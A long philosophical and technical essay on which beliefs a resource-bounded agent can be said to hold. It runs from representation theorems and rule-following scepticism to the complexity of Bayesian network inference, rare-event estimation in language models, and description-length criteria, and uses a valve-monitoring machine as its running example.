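The result depends on the choice of rules. Many people find it harder to infer "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q" than to infer "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". Jago notes that in a standard system with only the easier rule, deriving the harder one takes seven steps. The interpreter can take an artificial agent's rules from its program, but for people has to choose rules that fit how they reason.

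Fan models avoid omniscience, but they make belief depend on what the interpreter wants to explain. If explaining why the machine sounded an alarm takes one step and explaining why it ordered a pump takes four, the same machine has more beliefs when someone asks about the pump. Jago accepts some of this, and compares the boundary of belief to the boundary between red and orange, which we can draw in different places for different purposes. Also, with *k* = 1, a machine that can infer either that the alarm is on or that the pressure is low counts as believing both, even though no single step gives it both conclusions. The model describes what the agent could come to accept, which Audi would call a disposition to believe.

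### From preferences to numbers

Ramsey thought that the difference between firmer and weaker belief lay in how far we would act on the belief, and said he could not recognise any feeling that marked it. Suppes (2007), in *Where do Bayesian priors come from?*, quotes these remarks and complains that Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage said very little about how people acquire their degrees of belief. For an interpretationist this gap matters less than it seems, because a theory that attributes credences on the basis of choices does not have to explain how those credences arose.

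The mathematical basis for reading them off is a representation theorem. The best known is Savage's, which turns an agent's preferences among acts into a probability function *P* and a utility function *u*. The agent ranks acts by their expected utility:

EU(*f*) = sum of *P*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)) over all states *s*,

where *f*(*s*) is what act *f* brings about in state *s*. (This is the form for finitely many states. Savage's own setting needs infinitely many.) Only one probability function will do, given this way of combining the two, and the utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

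To see where the uniqueness comes from, suppose the valve machine treats all 1,024 results of ten coin tosses as equally likely. It would rather win a dollar if valve 7 fails than if the tosses produce one of 20 listed results, but it would choose the tosses if 21 results were listed. Its credence that valve 7 fails must then lie between 20/1,024 and 21/1,024, or roughly between 0.0195 and 0.0205. Each extra toss can halve this interval, but narrowing it to a single number takes preferences about ever longer series of tosses, without limit. Savage's postulates guarantee these comparisons by requiring the agent to rank all acts and to be able to divide the world into events as improbable as one likes, but a finite agent makes only finitely many comparisons.

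If some comparisons are missing, probability functions that fit all the machine's preferences can still differ widely. Suppose the machine ranks only bets on coins and on single valves, and its preferences imply a failure probability of 0.01 for each of valves 3 and 41. A function on which the two valves fail independently fits these preferences and gives a probability of 0.0001 that both fail. A function on which they always fail together fits just as well and gives 0.01.

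Even a complete set of preferences determines an agent's credences only if we also make an assumption about its values. Suppose an agent would pay the same for a bet that wins a prize if valve 7 fails as for a bet that wins the same prize if valve 8 fails. It may consider the two failures equally likely. Or it may consider the failure of valve 7 half as likely but value the prize twice as much when that happens, perhaps because valve 7 supplies the agent's cooling water. Savage's framework excludes the second possibility by assuming that a consequence has the same value in every state.

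Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that Savage's theorem does not show that an agent's degrees of belief are probabilities. Suppose we take any agent that the theorem describes and replace each credence *P*(*E*) with *b*(*E*) = 9 × *P*(*E*) + 1. A credence of 0.02 that an event will happen becomes 1.18, and the credence of 0.98 that it won't becomes 9.82. These add up to 11 instead of 1, so the new numbers break the laws of probability. But if we also change the decision rule, so that the agent subtracts 1 and divides by 9 before weighing its options, every preference stays the same. The two sets of numbers seem to differ only in scale, like temperatures in Fahrenheit and Celsius. Even so, we chose the scale, and the agent's choices don't explain why its beliefs should obey the laws of probability rather than the laws that *b* obeys.

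In 2011, Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg objected more broadly that real people's preferences violate the postulates, so the theorem assigns them no credences at all. Even if someone did satisfy the postulates, they argued, the theorem would not show that the numbers in the representation describe states that help to produce the person's choices, rather than just conveniently summarising those choices. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek had argued in 2007 that someone can have credences without having preferences from which to derive them. Their example was a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes but may still consider some things more likely than others.

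A committed interpretationist can reply that a credence is nothing more than the pattern of choices, and that the monk would have preferences in other circumstances. But a bounded agent's actual choices leave gaps in the pattern. To fill them with choices the agent would make, the interpretationist must decide what it would do with options it cannot understand.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised this difficulty about meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic replies that you have always meant quus by "plus", so if you still mean the same thing, you should have said 5. The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise. All your earlier answers fit quus as well as they fit plus, so the sceptic asks what fact about you makes it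 true that you meant plus.

Kripke argues that your being disposed to say 125 does not settle that you meant addition, because your dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so a rule that agrees with addition on every pair you could manage but differs beyond that fits all your dispositions. You are also disposed to make some mistakes, and nobody thinks these are part of what you mean by "plus".

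The same problem arises for credences. Suppose again that each valve in a large plant works with probability 0.99, and that the machine has time for only a million multiplications. On the ordinary rule, the probability that the first *n* valves all work is 0.99 to the power *n*. A bent rule gives the same probability for *n* up to a million and 0.5 for every larger *n*. For the first 1,000,001 valves, the ordinary rule gives about 10^−4365 and the bent rule gives 0.5. But the machine cannot finish the ordinary rule's calculation in time and never places a bet that depends on the result, so every answer it can give fits both rules.

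One reply is to idealise. We could ask what the machine would answer if it had more time and more memory, and if it repeats a simple loop, it would presumably go on multiplying. This helps in some cases, but it requires us to say which limits to remove. Suppose the program contains a line that reads "after a million steps, stop and print 0.5". If we give the machine more time and leave the program alone, it follows the bent rule. If we delete the line, we are asking about a different program. Kripke pointed out that whether a machine is working properly depends on what its designer intended, and we cannot read that off the machine itself. People are harder still, since nobody knows what you would say about a number with a trillion digits if your brain were large enough to hold it. You might go mad. If we add that the enlarged brain must still follow the same rule, we have assumed the fact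 that we were trying to find. (There is also the problem of whether to blame a wrong answer on the agent's beliefs or on its method of calculation.)

David Lewis replied differently in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He argued that some properties and rules are objectively more natural than others, regardless of our language or interests. When several interpretations fit an agent's behaviour equally well, the correct one assigns the agent the most natural contents. Addition is more natural than quus, whose definition needs an extra clause about 57. The bent rule for valves likewise needs an extra clause about a million, so on his view the machine's credence about 1,000,001 valves is the tiny number, not 0.5.

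This reply gives the machine determinate credences about events it cannot consider. It also lets us credit the machine with a simple rule even where it would have stopped, without assuming anything about a bigger machine. But it works only if naturalness is as objective as Lewis believed. Someone who took quus as basic would need an extra clause to define plus. We could make "simpler" exact by counting the bits in a description, but the count depends on the language. Two rules can also tie for naturalness. If a machine bets only on single valves, its bets fit both "valves 3 and 41 fail independently" and "valves 3 and 41 always fail together", and neither rule is obviously more natural.

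### Knowing everything the agent would do

Having too little behaviour to go on may not explain all these troubles. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent acts on a world model. They derive bounds on what an observer can conclude from behaviour alone about how the agent will act in an environment where nobody has seen it. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, assume an observer with much more information, who knows the probabilities of the system's responses to every possible sequence of inputs. Time moves in steps, and the sets of inputs and outputs are finite.

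The theorist interprets the system by inventing an environment, which represents what the system believes about its surroundings, and a signal that marks success, which represents what it wants. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour is optimal, meaning that no other behaviour would give it a higher probability of succeeding at least once. The invented environment need not resemble the real one.

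On this definition, every system has at least one permissible interpretation, and in general it has many. Suppose a machine closes valve 5 whenever a gauge turns red. On one interpretation, it believes that red means a leak and wants to prevent leaks. On another, it believes that it will lose all chance of success unless it does exactly what it in fact does. McGregor and colleagues proved that a system's behaviour is the only optimal behaviour for some environment if and only if the system is deterministic. The second interpretation is enough to prove this for any deterministic system, though they doubt that it would ever be useful. Their framework gives no way to rank it below the more sensible first one, so an interpretationist would still need something like Lewis's preference for natural contents.

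They also asked whether an observer can treat the system as updating its beliefs. With unlimited memory and computing power, the answer is yes, but the updating may need an extra condition. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once and has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at the first step. If it succeeds, it enters room X, where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, it enters room Y, where only action B brings success. It cannot tell the rooms apart. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives room X a probability of 0.9, which seems to favour A. But the system should choose B, since its action matters only if it has failed so far. So the observer has to update the system's supposed beliefs on what it has sensed and done, and also on its not having succeeded yet, even if it has. Alternatively, the observer can choose an interpretation on which success happens at most once, and then ordinary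 Bayesian updating works.

McGregor and colleagues compare a bounded agent only with systems that have the same limits, such as the same amount of memory. They prove that the updating result still holds if the set of allowed behaviours is closed under splicing, meaning that following one allowed behaviour until a certain history has occurred and then switching to another is also allowed. This condition is sufficient for the result, but some memory limits violate it.

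*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) uses a version of the absent-minded driver, a well-known problem in decision theory. A driver passes two identical exits, must take the second to get home, and cannot remember whether he has already passed one. If he always exits or never exits, he fails. If he exits with probability *p* each time, he gets home with probability *p* × (1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = ½, where it equals ¼. No driver without memory can do better. But once he has passed the first exit, an observer who updates the driver's supposed beliefs will conclude that he is at the second and should certainly take it, yet he still takes it only half the time. Always driving on and always exiting need no memory, but switching from one to the other after the first exit does. The paper gives the proofs.

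A small machine can act as well as any machine of its size could, yet there may be no way to credit it with beliefs that both explain its behaviour and change as Bayes' rule requires. Interpretationists who define belief by rational updating would have to treat such a machine as irrational, even though it could not do better.

### One bounded agent interpreting another

The observer may also have limits. In *Reasoning about Other Agents' Beliefs under Bounded Resources*, Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2009) modelled agents that reason about one another's beliefs with limited working memory and one inference per time step. In 2010, two of these researchers proved that an agent is not guaranteed to ascribe the right beliefs to another when agents have bounded memory and computing power, even in the limit of time.

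Waiting may not help. Suppose a machine can hold only two sentences. It holds "valve 1 has failed", and its rules allow it to infer either "the alarm is on" or "the gate must close". If it always picks the alarm, it will never believe that the gate must close, although it could infer this in one step. Another machine that knows the first machine's rules and starting belief, but not which conclusion it picks, may guess wrongly and remain wrong.

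The same work from 2010 also shows that an agent's ascriptions do become correct in the limit if it knows the other agent's reasoning strategy, which is an order of preference among sentences. Kaplan and Schubert's observer gets this information by running a copy of the other agent's belief machine, since the copy picks the same conclusions. The observer is therefore relying on more than behaviour.

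## Does a compact model give its owner a belief about every event it covers?

A compact model is a short set of numbers or a short program that implies a probability for every event in a large space. A machine's bets on single valves may fit both the rule that valves 3 and 41 fail independently and the rule that they always fail together. If someone finds one of these rules in the machine's memory, as part of a compact model, there seems to be no need to choose between interpretations of its bets.

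The simplest model of the 100 valves consists of the number 0.01 and the assumption that each valve fails independently with that probability. An outcome in which *k* particular valves fail and the rest work then has probability 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100 − *k*). The probability of any event is a sum of such terms.

### An even number of failures

The probability that an even number of valves fail takes only about a hundred multiplications to work out, and we can see why by adding the valves one at a time. Let *e*(*n*) be the probability that an even number of the first *n* valves fail. When we add a valve, the new count is even if the old count was even and the new valve works, or if the old count was odd and the new valve fails. So

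*e*(*n* + 1) = 0.99 × *e*(*n*) + 0.01 × (1 − *e*(*n*)).

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

*e*(*n* + 1) − ½ = 0.98 × (*e*(*n*) − ½).

With no valves there are no failures, and zero is even, so *e*(0) is 1, which exceeds ½ by ½. Each added valve shrinks this gap by two per cent, so with 100 valves the probability is (1 + 0.98^100)/2, or about 0.566. The machine may never have considered this event, but the number it stores and the assumption of independence together determine the event's probability.

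### Bayesian networks

Real valves are rarely independent, because a cold day, for example, makes all of them more likely to fail. A Bayesian network is a compact model that allows for this. It consists of a diagram, in which arrows connect variables without ever forming a loop, and a table for each variable. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it, and its table gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. As Kwisthout explains in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, the probability of a complete outcome is the product of one entry from each table:

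Pr(*V*₁, …, *V*ₙ) = product of Pr(*V*ᵢ | parents of *V*ᵢ) over all *i*.

Suppose one day in five is cold, and each of 100 valves fails with probability 0.03 on a cold day and 0.005 on any other. Given the weather, the valves fail independently. The network needs one number for the weather and two for each valve, and these 201 numbers fit in less than a kilobyte. A full table for the weather and the valves would need 2^101 − 1 numbers, about 2.5 × 10^30. In general, a two-valued variable with *k* two-valued parents needs 2^*k* numbers, so 100 valves with at most three such parents each need no more than 800. Shimony (1994), in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*, notes that in many interesting cases the count grows only linearly with the number of variables.

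Each valve in this network still fails with probability 0.01 overall, since 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.01. But the probability that valves 3 and 41 both fail is now 0.0002, twice what it would be if failures were independent, and the probability of an even number of failures is about 0.647 instead of 0.566. Two machines can therefore assign the same failure probability to each valve and still have models that imply different probabilities for an event neither has considered.

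A network also fixes every conditional probability, such as the probability that valve 7 fails given some pattern of alarms. Harman feared that an agent would have to record a separate number for each combination of evidence. An agent with a network doesn't have to, but it still needs time to calculate the probabilities.

### When the implied number is hard to compute

In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that computing probabilities exactly in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution to any "yes" case can be checked in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem would give polynomial-time methods for everything in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

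A network can encode any logical formula, using a construction that Kwisthout describes. Each simple sentence in the formula becomes a fair coin, and each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a variable whose table copies that word's truth table. The last variable is true exactly when the coins make the whole formula true. With *n* coins, the probability that it is true is the number of coin outcomes that make the formula true, divided by 2^*n*. For "neither *A* nor *B*, and not *C*", only one of the eight outcomes works, so the probability is 1/8. For a long formula, deciding whether this probability is above zero is the satisfiability problem, a standard example of a hard problem in NP.

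Exact inference is probably harder, since the number of solutions to the formula can be calculated from the exact probability. Dan Roth's *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1996) showed that exact inference is #P-complete, or as hard as any problem of counting the solutions to a problem in NP. Roth proved in the conference version (1993) that counting is hard even for some formulas whose satisfiability is easy to decide. Suppose a plant stops if at least one valve fails in every pair on a list. The plant can stop, because all the valves might fail, but counting the combinations of failures that stop it is intractable in general.

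Approximate answers are hard to compute too. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can estimate every conditional probability in every network with a guaranteed error below ½, which is the largest error an agent can make by always answering 0.5. The result holds even with only one variable as evidence and at most three parents per variable. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that no fast randomised method can achieve such accuracy even most of the time, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised method.

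A method that guaranteed even such a crude estimate would let us find a solution to any formula that has one. Given a formula encoded in a network, we estimate the probability that the first coin landed heads, given that the formula is true. If the estimate is at least ½, the true probability is above zero, so some solution has heads there, and we fix the coin at heads. If the estimate is below ½, some solution has tails, and we fix it at tails. We then do the same with the next coin. After one estimate per coin we have a complete assignment, which is a solution if the formula has any, and we can check it quickly.

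These theorems concern methods that must work for every network, so they don't imply that any particular machine's question is hard. The example of the valves and cold weather is easy. Kwisthout notes that exact computation is fast if each variable has few values and the network has low treewidth, which roughly means that its connections are local. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, point out that their hardness result applies to networks with conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. If a variable's parents can change its probabilities only by a limited factor, and the evidence involves only a few variables, a randomised method can estimate conditional probabilities quickly. The condition on probabilities holds for a valve that is six times as likely to fail in the cold, but not for one that always fails when its pump stops and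 never fails otherwise.

### Estimating by simulation

When there is no evidence to condition on, a rough estimate of an event's probability is often easy to get even if exact computation is hard. The machine can use a method called forward sampling. It simulates a day by drawing a value for the weather and then for each valve, always drawing a variable's parents before the variable itself. After simulating many days, it reports the fraction on which the event happened.

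Poole and Mackworth, in *Stochastic Simulation*, a section of their textbook on AI, use Hoeffding's inequality to work out how many samples this takes. If *p* is the true probability and *s* is the fraction in *n* independent samples, then

P(|*s* − *p*| > ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2*n*ε²).

Drawing 18,445 samples is enough to keep the error to at most 0.01 in at least 95 per cent of cases. The formula doesn't include the number of variables, so the same sample count works for 100 valves or a million, although each sample takes longer with more valves.

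For the mesh of pipes between a reservoir and a town, brute force would take trillions of years, but the machine can estimate the probability to within 0.01 in well under a second. It simulates many days, and for each one it follows the open pipes from the reservoir to see whether they reach the town, which takes a few hundred steps. It can't get much closer with this method, because each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many samples. The method also requires that each check be quick. If one check took a year, the 18,445 checks would take 18,445 years.

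### Unlikely evidence and rare events

Evidence makes simulation harder. The simplest way to estimate a probability given some evidence is to discard every sample in which the evidence is false. In one of Poole and Mackworth's examples, a fire has probability 0.01, and smoke appears with probability 0.9 if there is a fire and 0.01 if there isn't. Out of 1,000 samples, about 19 contain smoke, nine with a fire and ten without. So the method discards 98 per cent of the samples to estimate the probability of a fire given smoke, which is 0.476.

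Suppose instead that the evidence comes from 20 sensors, each of which independently has an even chance of raising an alarm. Each pattern of alarms has a probability of about one in a million, so the agent would have to draw about 19 billion samples to keep 18,445 that match the evidence. With 100 sensors, it would have to draw about 2 × 10^34. Evidence this improbable is common, because every pattern is equally unlikely and one of them has to occur. An agent with many senses nearly always has evidence like this.

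Importance sampling can help. The machine draws from a different distribution that produces useful cases more often, and weights each sample to correct for the change. In the fire example, it could simulate a fire half the time. Each sample with a fire then gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each sample without one gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The machine multiplies each weight by the probability of smoke in that case instead of simulating the smoke. Of 1,000 samples, about 500 then have weight 0.018 and 500 have weight 0.0198. The samples with a fire have 9 of the total weight of 18.9, which is again 0.476, and the machine discards no samples. This works because we already knew that smoke makes fire more likely. If the evidence is that a long formula is true, we would have to find solutions to the formula to know where to sample, which is the hard problem we started with.

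Rare events are hard to estimate by simulation even without evidence. If the machine simulates 18,445 days to estimate an event with probability 10^−10, the event will almost certainly never occur in the simulation, and the estimate will be 0. This is within 0.01 of the truth, but the machine would give the same estimate for an event with probability 10^−20. If the event would cost ten billion dollars, fair insurance against it costs a dollar at the first probability and practically nothing at the second. To estimate a probability of 10^−10 to within a tenth of its value, with 95 per cent confidence, the machine needs nearly four trillion samples. It may be unable to determine how many it needs, since the number is finite only if the probability is above zero. Dagum and Chavez (1993) point out in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that deciding whether the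 probability is above zero is NP-hard.

Cognitive scientists often suggest that the mind handles hard inference problems by solving them only approximately. In *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, Kwisthout and van Rooij argue that most forms of approximation are as intractable as exact inference unless something restricts the problems the mind faces. They ask anyone who proposes an approximation to define it, name the restrictions, prove that the restrictions make it fast, and give evidence that they hold for people. They describe a method for finding one kind of explanation by majority vote over random samples. It is fast if connections are local, variables have few values, and the best explanation seldom depends on the unobserved details. They have no direct evidence that people's beliefs meet this last condition.

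### Language models

A language model is a program that takes some text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. In effect, the model is a Bayesian network in which every token has all the earlier ones as parents. Its conditional probability tables would be too large to store, so a neural network computes each row when needed.

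The probability of any particular answer is therefore easy to compute. The probability that an answer has some property, such as recommending that someone close valve 5, is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that have it. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, there are about 10^468 strings of 100 tokens, too many to sum over. But generating text is a form of forward sampling, and 18,445 sampled answers are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.01. The prompt is evidence that comes before the answer, so the program can easily condition on it by keeping its tokens fixed and sampling the rest. Conditioning on how the answer ends is much harder.

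These are probabilities of text, not necessarily credences in what the text says. A model may give a popular misquotation a high probability just because people often write it.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs too rare to find by plain sampling. They drew inputs at random, always took the model's most probable token as its output, and estimated how often a particular token would come out. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and chose tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always return 0. To get reference values, they ran each model on more than four billion random inputs of each type. This gives only about four hits for a token with probability 10^−9, so the reference values are rough for the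 rarest tokens.

The importance sampling methods searched for inputs that produce the token. Another method, which needed no search, recorded the model's internal state just before the output for many random inputs, split each state into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 observed states into about four billion artificial ones, but the estimate is reliable only if the two parts are independent. Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling generally did best.

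Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that searching for inputs often fails for the rarest tokens and gives an estimate of 0, while recombining internal states tends to overestimate. Their own method works in stages. Each stage keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the token and makes altered copies of them for the next stage. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage, so nine stages that each keep a tenth would give 10^−9. The altered copies follow a distribution fitted to the observed states, so an error in that fit carries over into the estimate.

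When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. So the best number to report depends partly on how heavily each kind of error is penalised, even though the model and the distribution of inputs fix the true number.

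### Is implying a probability the same as believing it?

Some AI researchers equate an agent's beliefs with the probabilities its model implies. In *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, Milch and Koller (2000) represent agents' beliefs compactly with a Bayesian network. An agent believes a formula to degree at least *r* if the network gives the formula at least that probability, conditional on what the agent has observed. Their example is a crisis in which Iraq may develop a missile to deliver anthrax. They ask whether Iraq, before deciding to attack a US air base, would be at least 80 per cent sure of high or medium casualties. With their numbers, the answer is yes only if the vaccine doesn't work and Iraq has developed the missile. On this definition, an agent has a credence in every formula the network covers, however long, provided the agent's observations have a probability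 above zero.

The best argument for this view is that the number depends on the agent's own state, not on what an interpreter wants to explain or which of two rules is more natural. The number also doesn't change when someone installs a faster processor, as it would if the machine had credences only in events it could work out before a deadline. And it gives the machine's estimates something to be right or wrong about. When the machine simulates the pipes and gets 0.61 in one run and 0.60 in the next, we don't want to say that it changed its mind about the town's water.

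A number can follow from an agent's state without affecting what the agent does. Suppose two machines store the same model of independent valves. The first also has a procedure for calculating the probability of an even number of failures. The second has no way to handle such events, and it prices any bet it can't evaluate at 50 cents on the dollar. Someone offers each machine a ticket for 52 cents that pays a dollar if an even number of valves fail. The first machine buys it, since the ticket is worth 56.6 cents by its model, and the second refuses. On de Finetti's definition, the second machine's credence is 0.5, whatever its model implies. Reminding this machine of the model wouldn't change its decision, because it can't use the model to work out what the ticket is worth. This weakens the reply that the machine has the belief but fails to act on it, like someone who forgets an appointment,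 since a reminder would get that person to the appointment.

The unsigned blog post *Some issues with Bayesian epistemology* goes further. It finds no reason why a feasible theory of decision must give an agent beliefs at all, rather than just internal states and actions, and compares this with programs that compute answers only when a query arrives. Some philosophers similarly hold that people form beliefs when they need them. This view is too strong for the pipe example. The machine never computes the exact probability that water reaches the town, but if its stored numbers implied 0.70 instead of 0.60, its estimates and the prices it would pay for bets would both rise by about 0.10. The implied probability therefore helps to explain what the machine does.

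An agent may not even need to estimate an event's probability to act on its model. Huggins notes that, under reasonable assumptions, there are distributions from which a computer can sample quickly but whose probabilities it cannot compute quickly. Each morning, a machine that dispatches repair crews could simulate one day from such a distribution and send the crews to prepare for whatever happens in the simulation. Over many mornings, it would prepare for each event about as often as the event's probability under the model implies, without calculating that probability.

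The case for calling an implied probability a credence is strong when the agent's answers or actions would change with it, and weak when they wouldn't. How hard the exact number is to compute doesn't affect this. The probability for the pipes guides the machine even though it is hard to compute. The probability of an even number of failures is easy to compute, but it has no effect on what the machine without the procedure does.

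### Small worlds

Even a model that guides an agent may leave out much of what the agent takes into account. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage thought people should apply his theory to small worlds, which ignore most of the distinctions between states of the world. Taken to its extreme, the advice to look before you leap would require a person to choose one plan for the rest of their life in light of every possible state. Savage thought this ridiculous, since nobody could plan even a picnic that way. In a small world for the valves, the description of a state includes whether valve 7 fails, but not whether rust or sabotage caused the failure. The model gives no probability for sabotage, so it can't give the machine a credence about it.

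The model can also give the wrong number for events it does cover. It treats the valves as independent, so it gives a probability of 10^−200 that all 100 fail. Suppose the machine's builders left floods out of the model to keep it simple, but another part of its memory records that the plant floods about once in a million days and that a flood disables every valve. A sensible agent with this information should have a credence of about one in a million that all the valves fail. Yet floods hardly affect the probability of an even number of failures, which stays at 0.566. So the same model may give the machine's credence in one event and be far off about its credence in another.

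The builders could add a variable for floods, but the model would always leave something else out. Savage saw that a small world can satisfy all his postulates and still give probabilities that differ from those of a larger world. Kathryn Laskey's "bounded Bayesian" searches through small models to approximate a larger one that it can't write down. If the agent has no larger model, it isn't clear what the small ones approximate.

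In *Embedded World-Models*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider agents that are smaller than the world they reason about. Such an agent might have the right model but work out its consequences only roughly, which differs from what Bayesians usually mean by knowing something. It might also have several models at different levels of detail, which may contradict one another, and mostly use the crude ones to save effort. If the valve machine uses the independent model for daily repairs and the weather model for ordering parts, it has two implied probabilities for an even number of failures, 0.566 and 0.647. Both are exact, but the models don't determine which one is the machine's credence.

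### Which probability functions could a machine have?

A larger model can't always solve the problem, because no machine can compute some probability functions. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, ignores limits on time and memory and asks which credences an agent could have if a computer program had to produce them. A real number is computable if some program can approximate it to within any margin of error we choose. Most real numbers are not computable, since there are more of them than programs. If there are finitely many outcomes, as with the valves, a probability function is computable exactly when every event's probability is a computable number. Any network whose tables contain ordinary decimals meets this condition, so time is the only obstacle for the valves.

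When there are infinitely many outcomes, some probability functions may be impossible to compute. De Finetti wanted to allow a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which each number has probability 0 but some number is certain to win. This obeys the ordinary addition law for any finite number of events. It breaks countable additivity, which extends that law to infinite sequences of events, because infinitely many zeros add up to 0, not 1. Lopez-Wild argues that no program can compute such a function. Suppose a program receives a set of numbers as an endless list and has to give the set's probability to within a quarter. If the list runs 1, 2, 3 and so on, the program must answer after reading finitely many entries, say a million. Those entries are consistent with a set that contains every number, which has probability 1, and with a set that contains only the first million, which has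 probability 0. No single answer is within a quarter of both.

Lopez-Wild concludes that a bounded agent whose credences are coherent must satisfy countable additivity. He states the theorem for every countably generated algebra, which covers nearly all the collections of events that statisticians use. But his argument depends on how events are described to the machine. Suppose we only ever give the machine a finite list of numbers and ask for its credence that a number on the list wins, or that a number not on the list wins. It can always answer 0 to the first kind of question and 1 to the second. These answers are coherent and easy to compute, but they violate countable additivity. So what a machine can have credences about depends partly on how it receives descriptions of events, even when it has unlimited time and memory.

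A machine that can compute its credence in every event may still have no program that computes its credences after it sees new evidence. Nathanael Ackerman, Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy proved that conditional probabilities are not always computable, even when the probabilities they come from are. This can't happen with 100 valves, because the machine can divide one finite sum by another if the evidence has a probability above zero, but it might happen in a richer model.

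## Can beliefs be defined over every event with a short description?

A machine can only consider an event through some description of it, so perhaps descriptions can settle which beliefs it has. Under one proposal, we fix a language for describing events and a length *k*. The machine's beliefs are then its credences in exactly those events whose description length, the number of bits in the shortest description, is at most *k*.

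The proposal has no standard statement or recognised author, but a similar idea is well known. In a short reference entry, Yudkowsky describes a limited version of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. The limited version considers only hypotheses that are below a fixed length and run within a fixed time. This restricts the hypotheses an agent uses, whereas the proposal restricts the events it has credences in.

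The length *k* need not be arbitrary. If the valve machine accepts questions of up to 1,400 bits, nobody can ask it about an event whose shortest description is longer, so it seems harmless to say that it has no belief about such an event. A faster processor would not change the list of beliefs.

### How many beliefs?

There are 2^(*k*+1) − 1 strings of at most *k* bits, counting the empty string, so the machine has fewer than 2^(*k*+1) beliefs. With *k* = 1,400, which is enough for a plan of the pipes between the reservoir and the town, the limit is about 5.5 × 10^421. But there are 2^(2^100) events about the 100 valves, so the machine has beliefs about almost none of them. Most of the events left out are sets of outcomes with no pattern, which nobody would need a belief about.

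The list is still far too long to store. Even with *k* = 42, there are about 8.8 trillion strings, and storing one bit for each would overfill a one-terabyte drive. That is also too few strings to give each of the roughly 17 trillion groups of ten valves its own description. So the machine needs a rule that takes a description and returns a credence, and the proposal doesn't supply one.

On this proposal, two machines with the same description language and length limit have beliefs about exactly the same events, even if their credences differ because one uses the independent model and the other the weather model. A third machine that accepts every question of up to 1,400 bits and always answers 0.5 would count as having as many beliefs as the other two.

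### The choice of language

An event with a short description in one language may have only long ones in another. Suppose the machine describes events with formulas that combine statements about single valves using "and", "or" and "not". V. M. Khrapchenko proved in 1971 that any such formula for "an even number of *n* valves fail" must mention valves at least *n*² times. For 100 valves, that is at least 10,000 mentions, or 70,000 bits at seven bits each. In a language with a word for "even", a few dozen bits are enough. With *k* = 1,400, only a machine that uses the second language has a belief about this event, even if a machine that uses the first stores the same failure probabilities.

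Languages that can express any computation, such as ordinary programming languages, differ less. In such a language, an event's description can be any program that takes an outcome and reports whether it belongs to the event. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1960s that for any two such languages *L* and *M* there is a constant *c* such that, for every event,

description length in *L* ≤ description length in *M* + *c*.

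This is the invariance theorem. The proof uses an interpreter, which is a program in *L* that runs programs written in *M*. Putting the interpreter in front of a description in *M* gives a description in *L*, and *c* is the length of the interpreter.

The theorem is most useful for objects whose descriptions are much longer than *c*, but here *c* may exceed the limit *k*. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits and *k* is 1,400, an event with a five-bit description in *M* may have no description in *L* within that limit. Any event has a one-bit description in some language. We can build such a language from an existing one by letting "1" describe the event and letting "0" followed by any old description mean what the old description meant. Every other event's description length grows by at most one bit.

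Duersch and Catanach (2021), in *Parsimonious Inference*, use description length to decide how plausible a statistical model is before seeing any data, and they propose to weight the description languages too. A language gets less weight if simulating it in the others takes a long program, with each extra bit roughly halving the weight. This would count against a language that gives a complicated event a one-bit description, because any program that simulates the language has to contain the event's full description. But they acknowledge that the result still depends on which languages we compare.

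The best language to use is probably the machine's own, the code in which it receives questions, since description length is then a fact about the machine. However, a software update that introduces a one-symbol abbreviation for a long phrase would give the machine new beliefs about valves, even though it had learned nothing about them.

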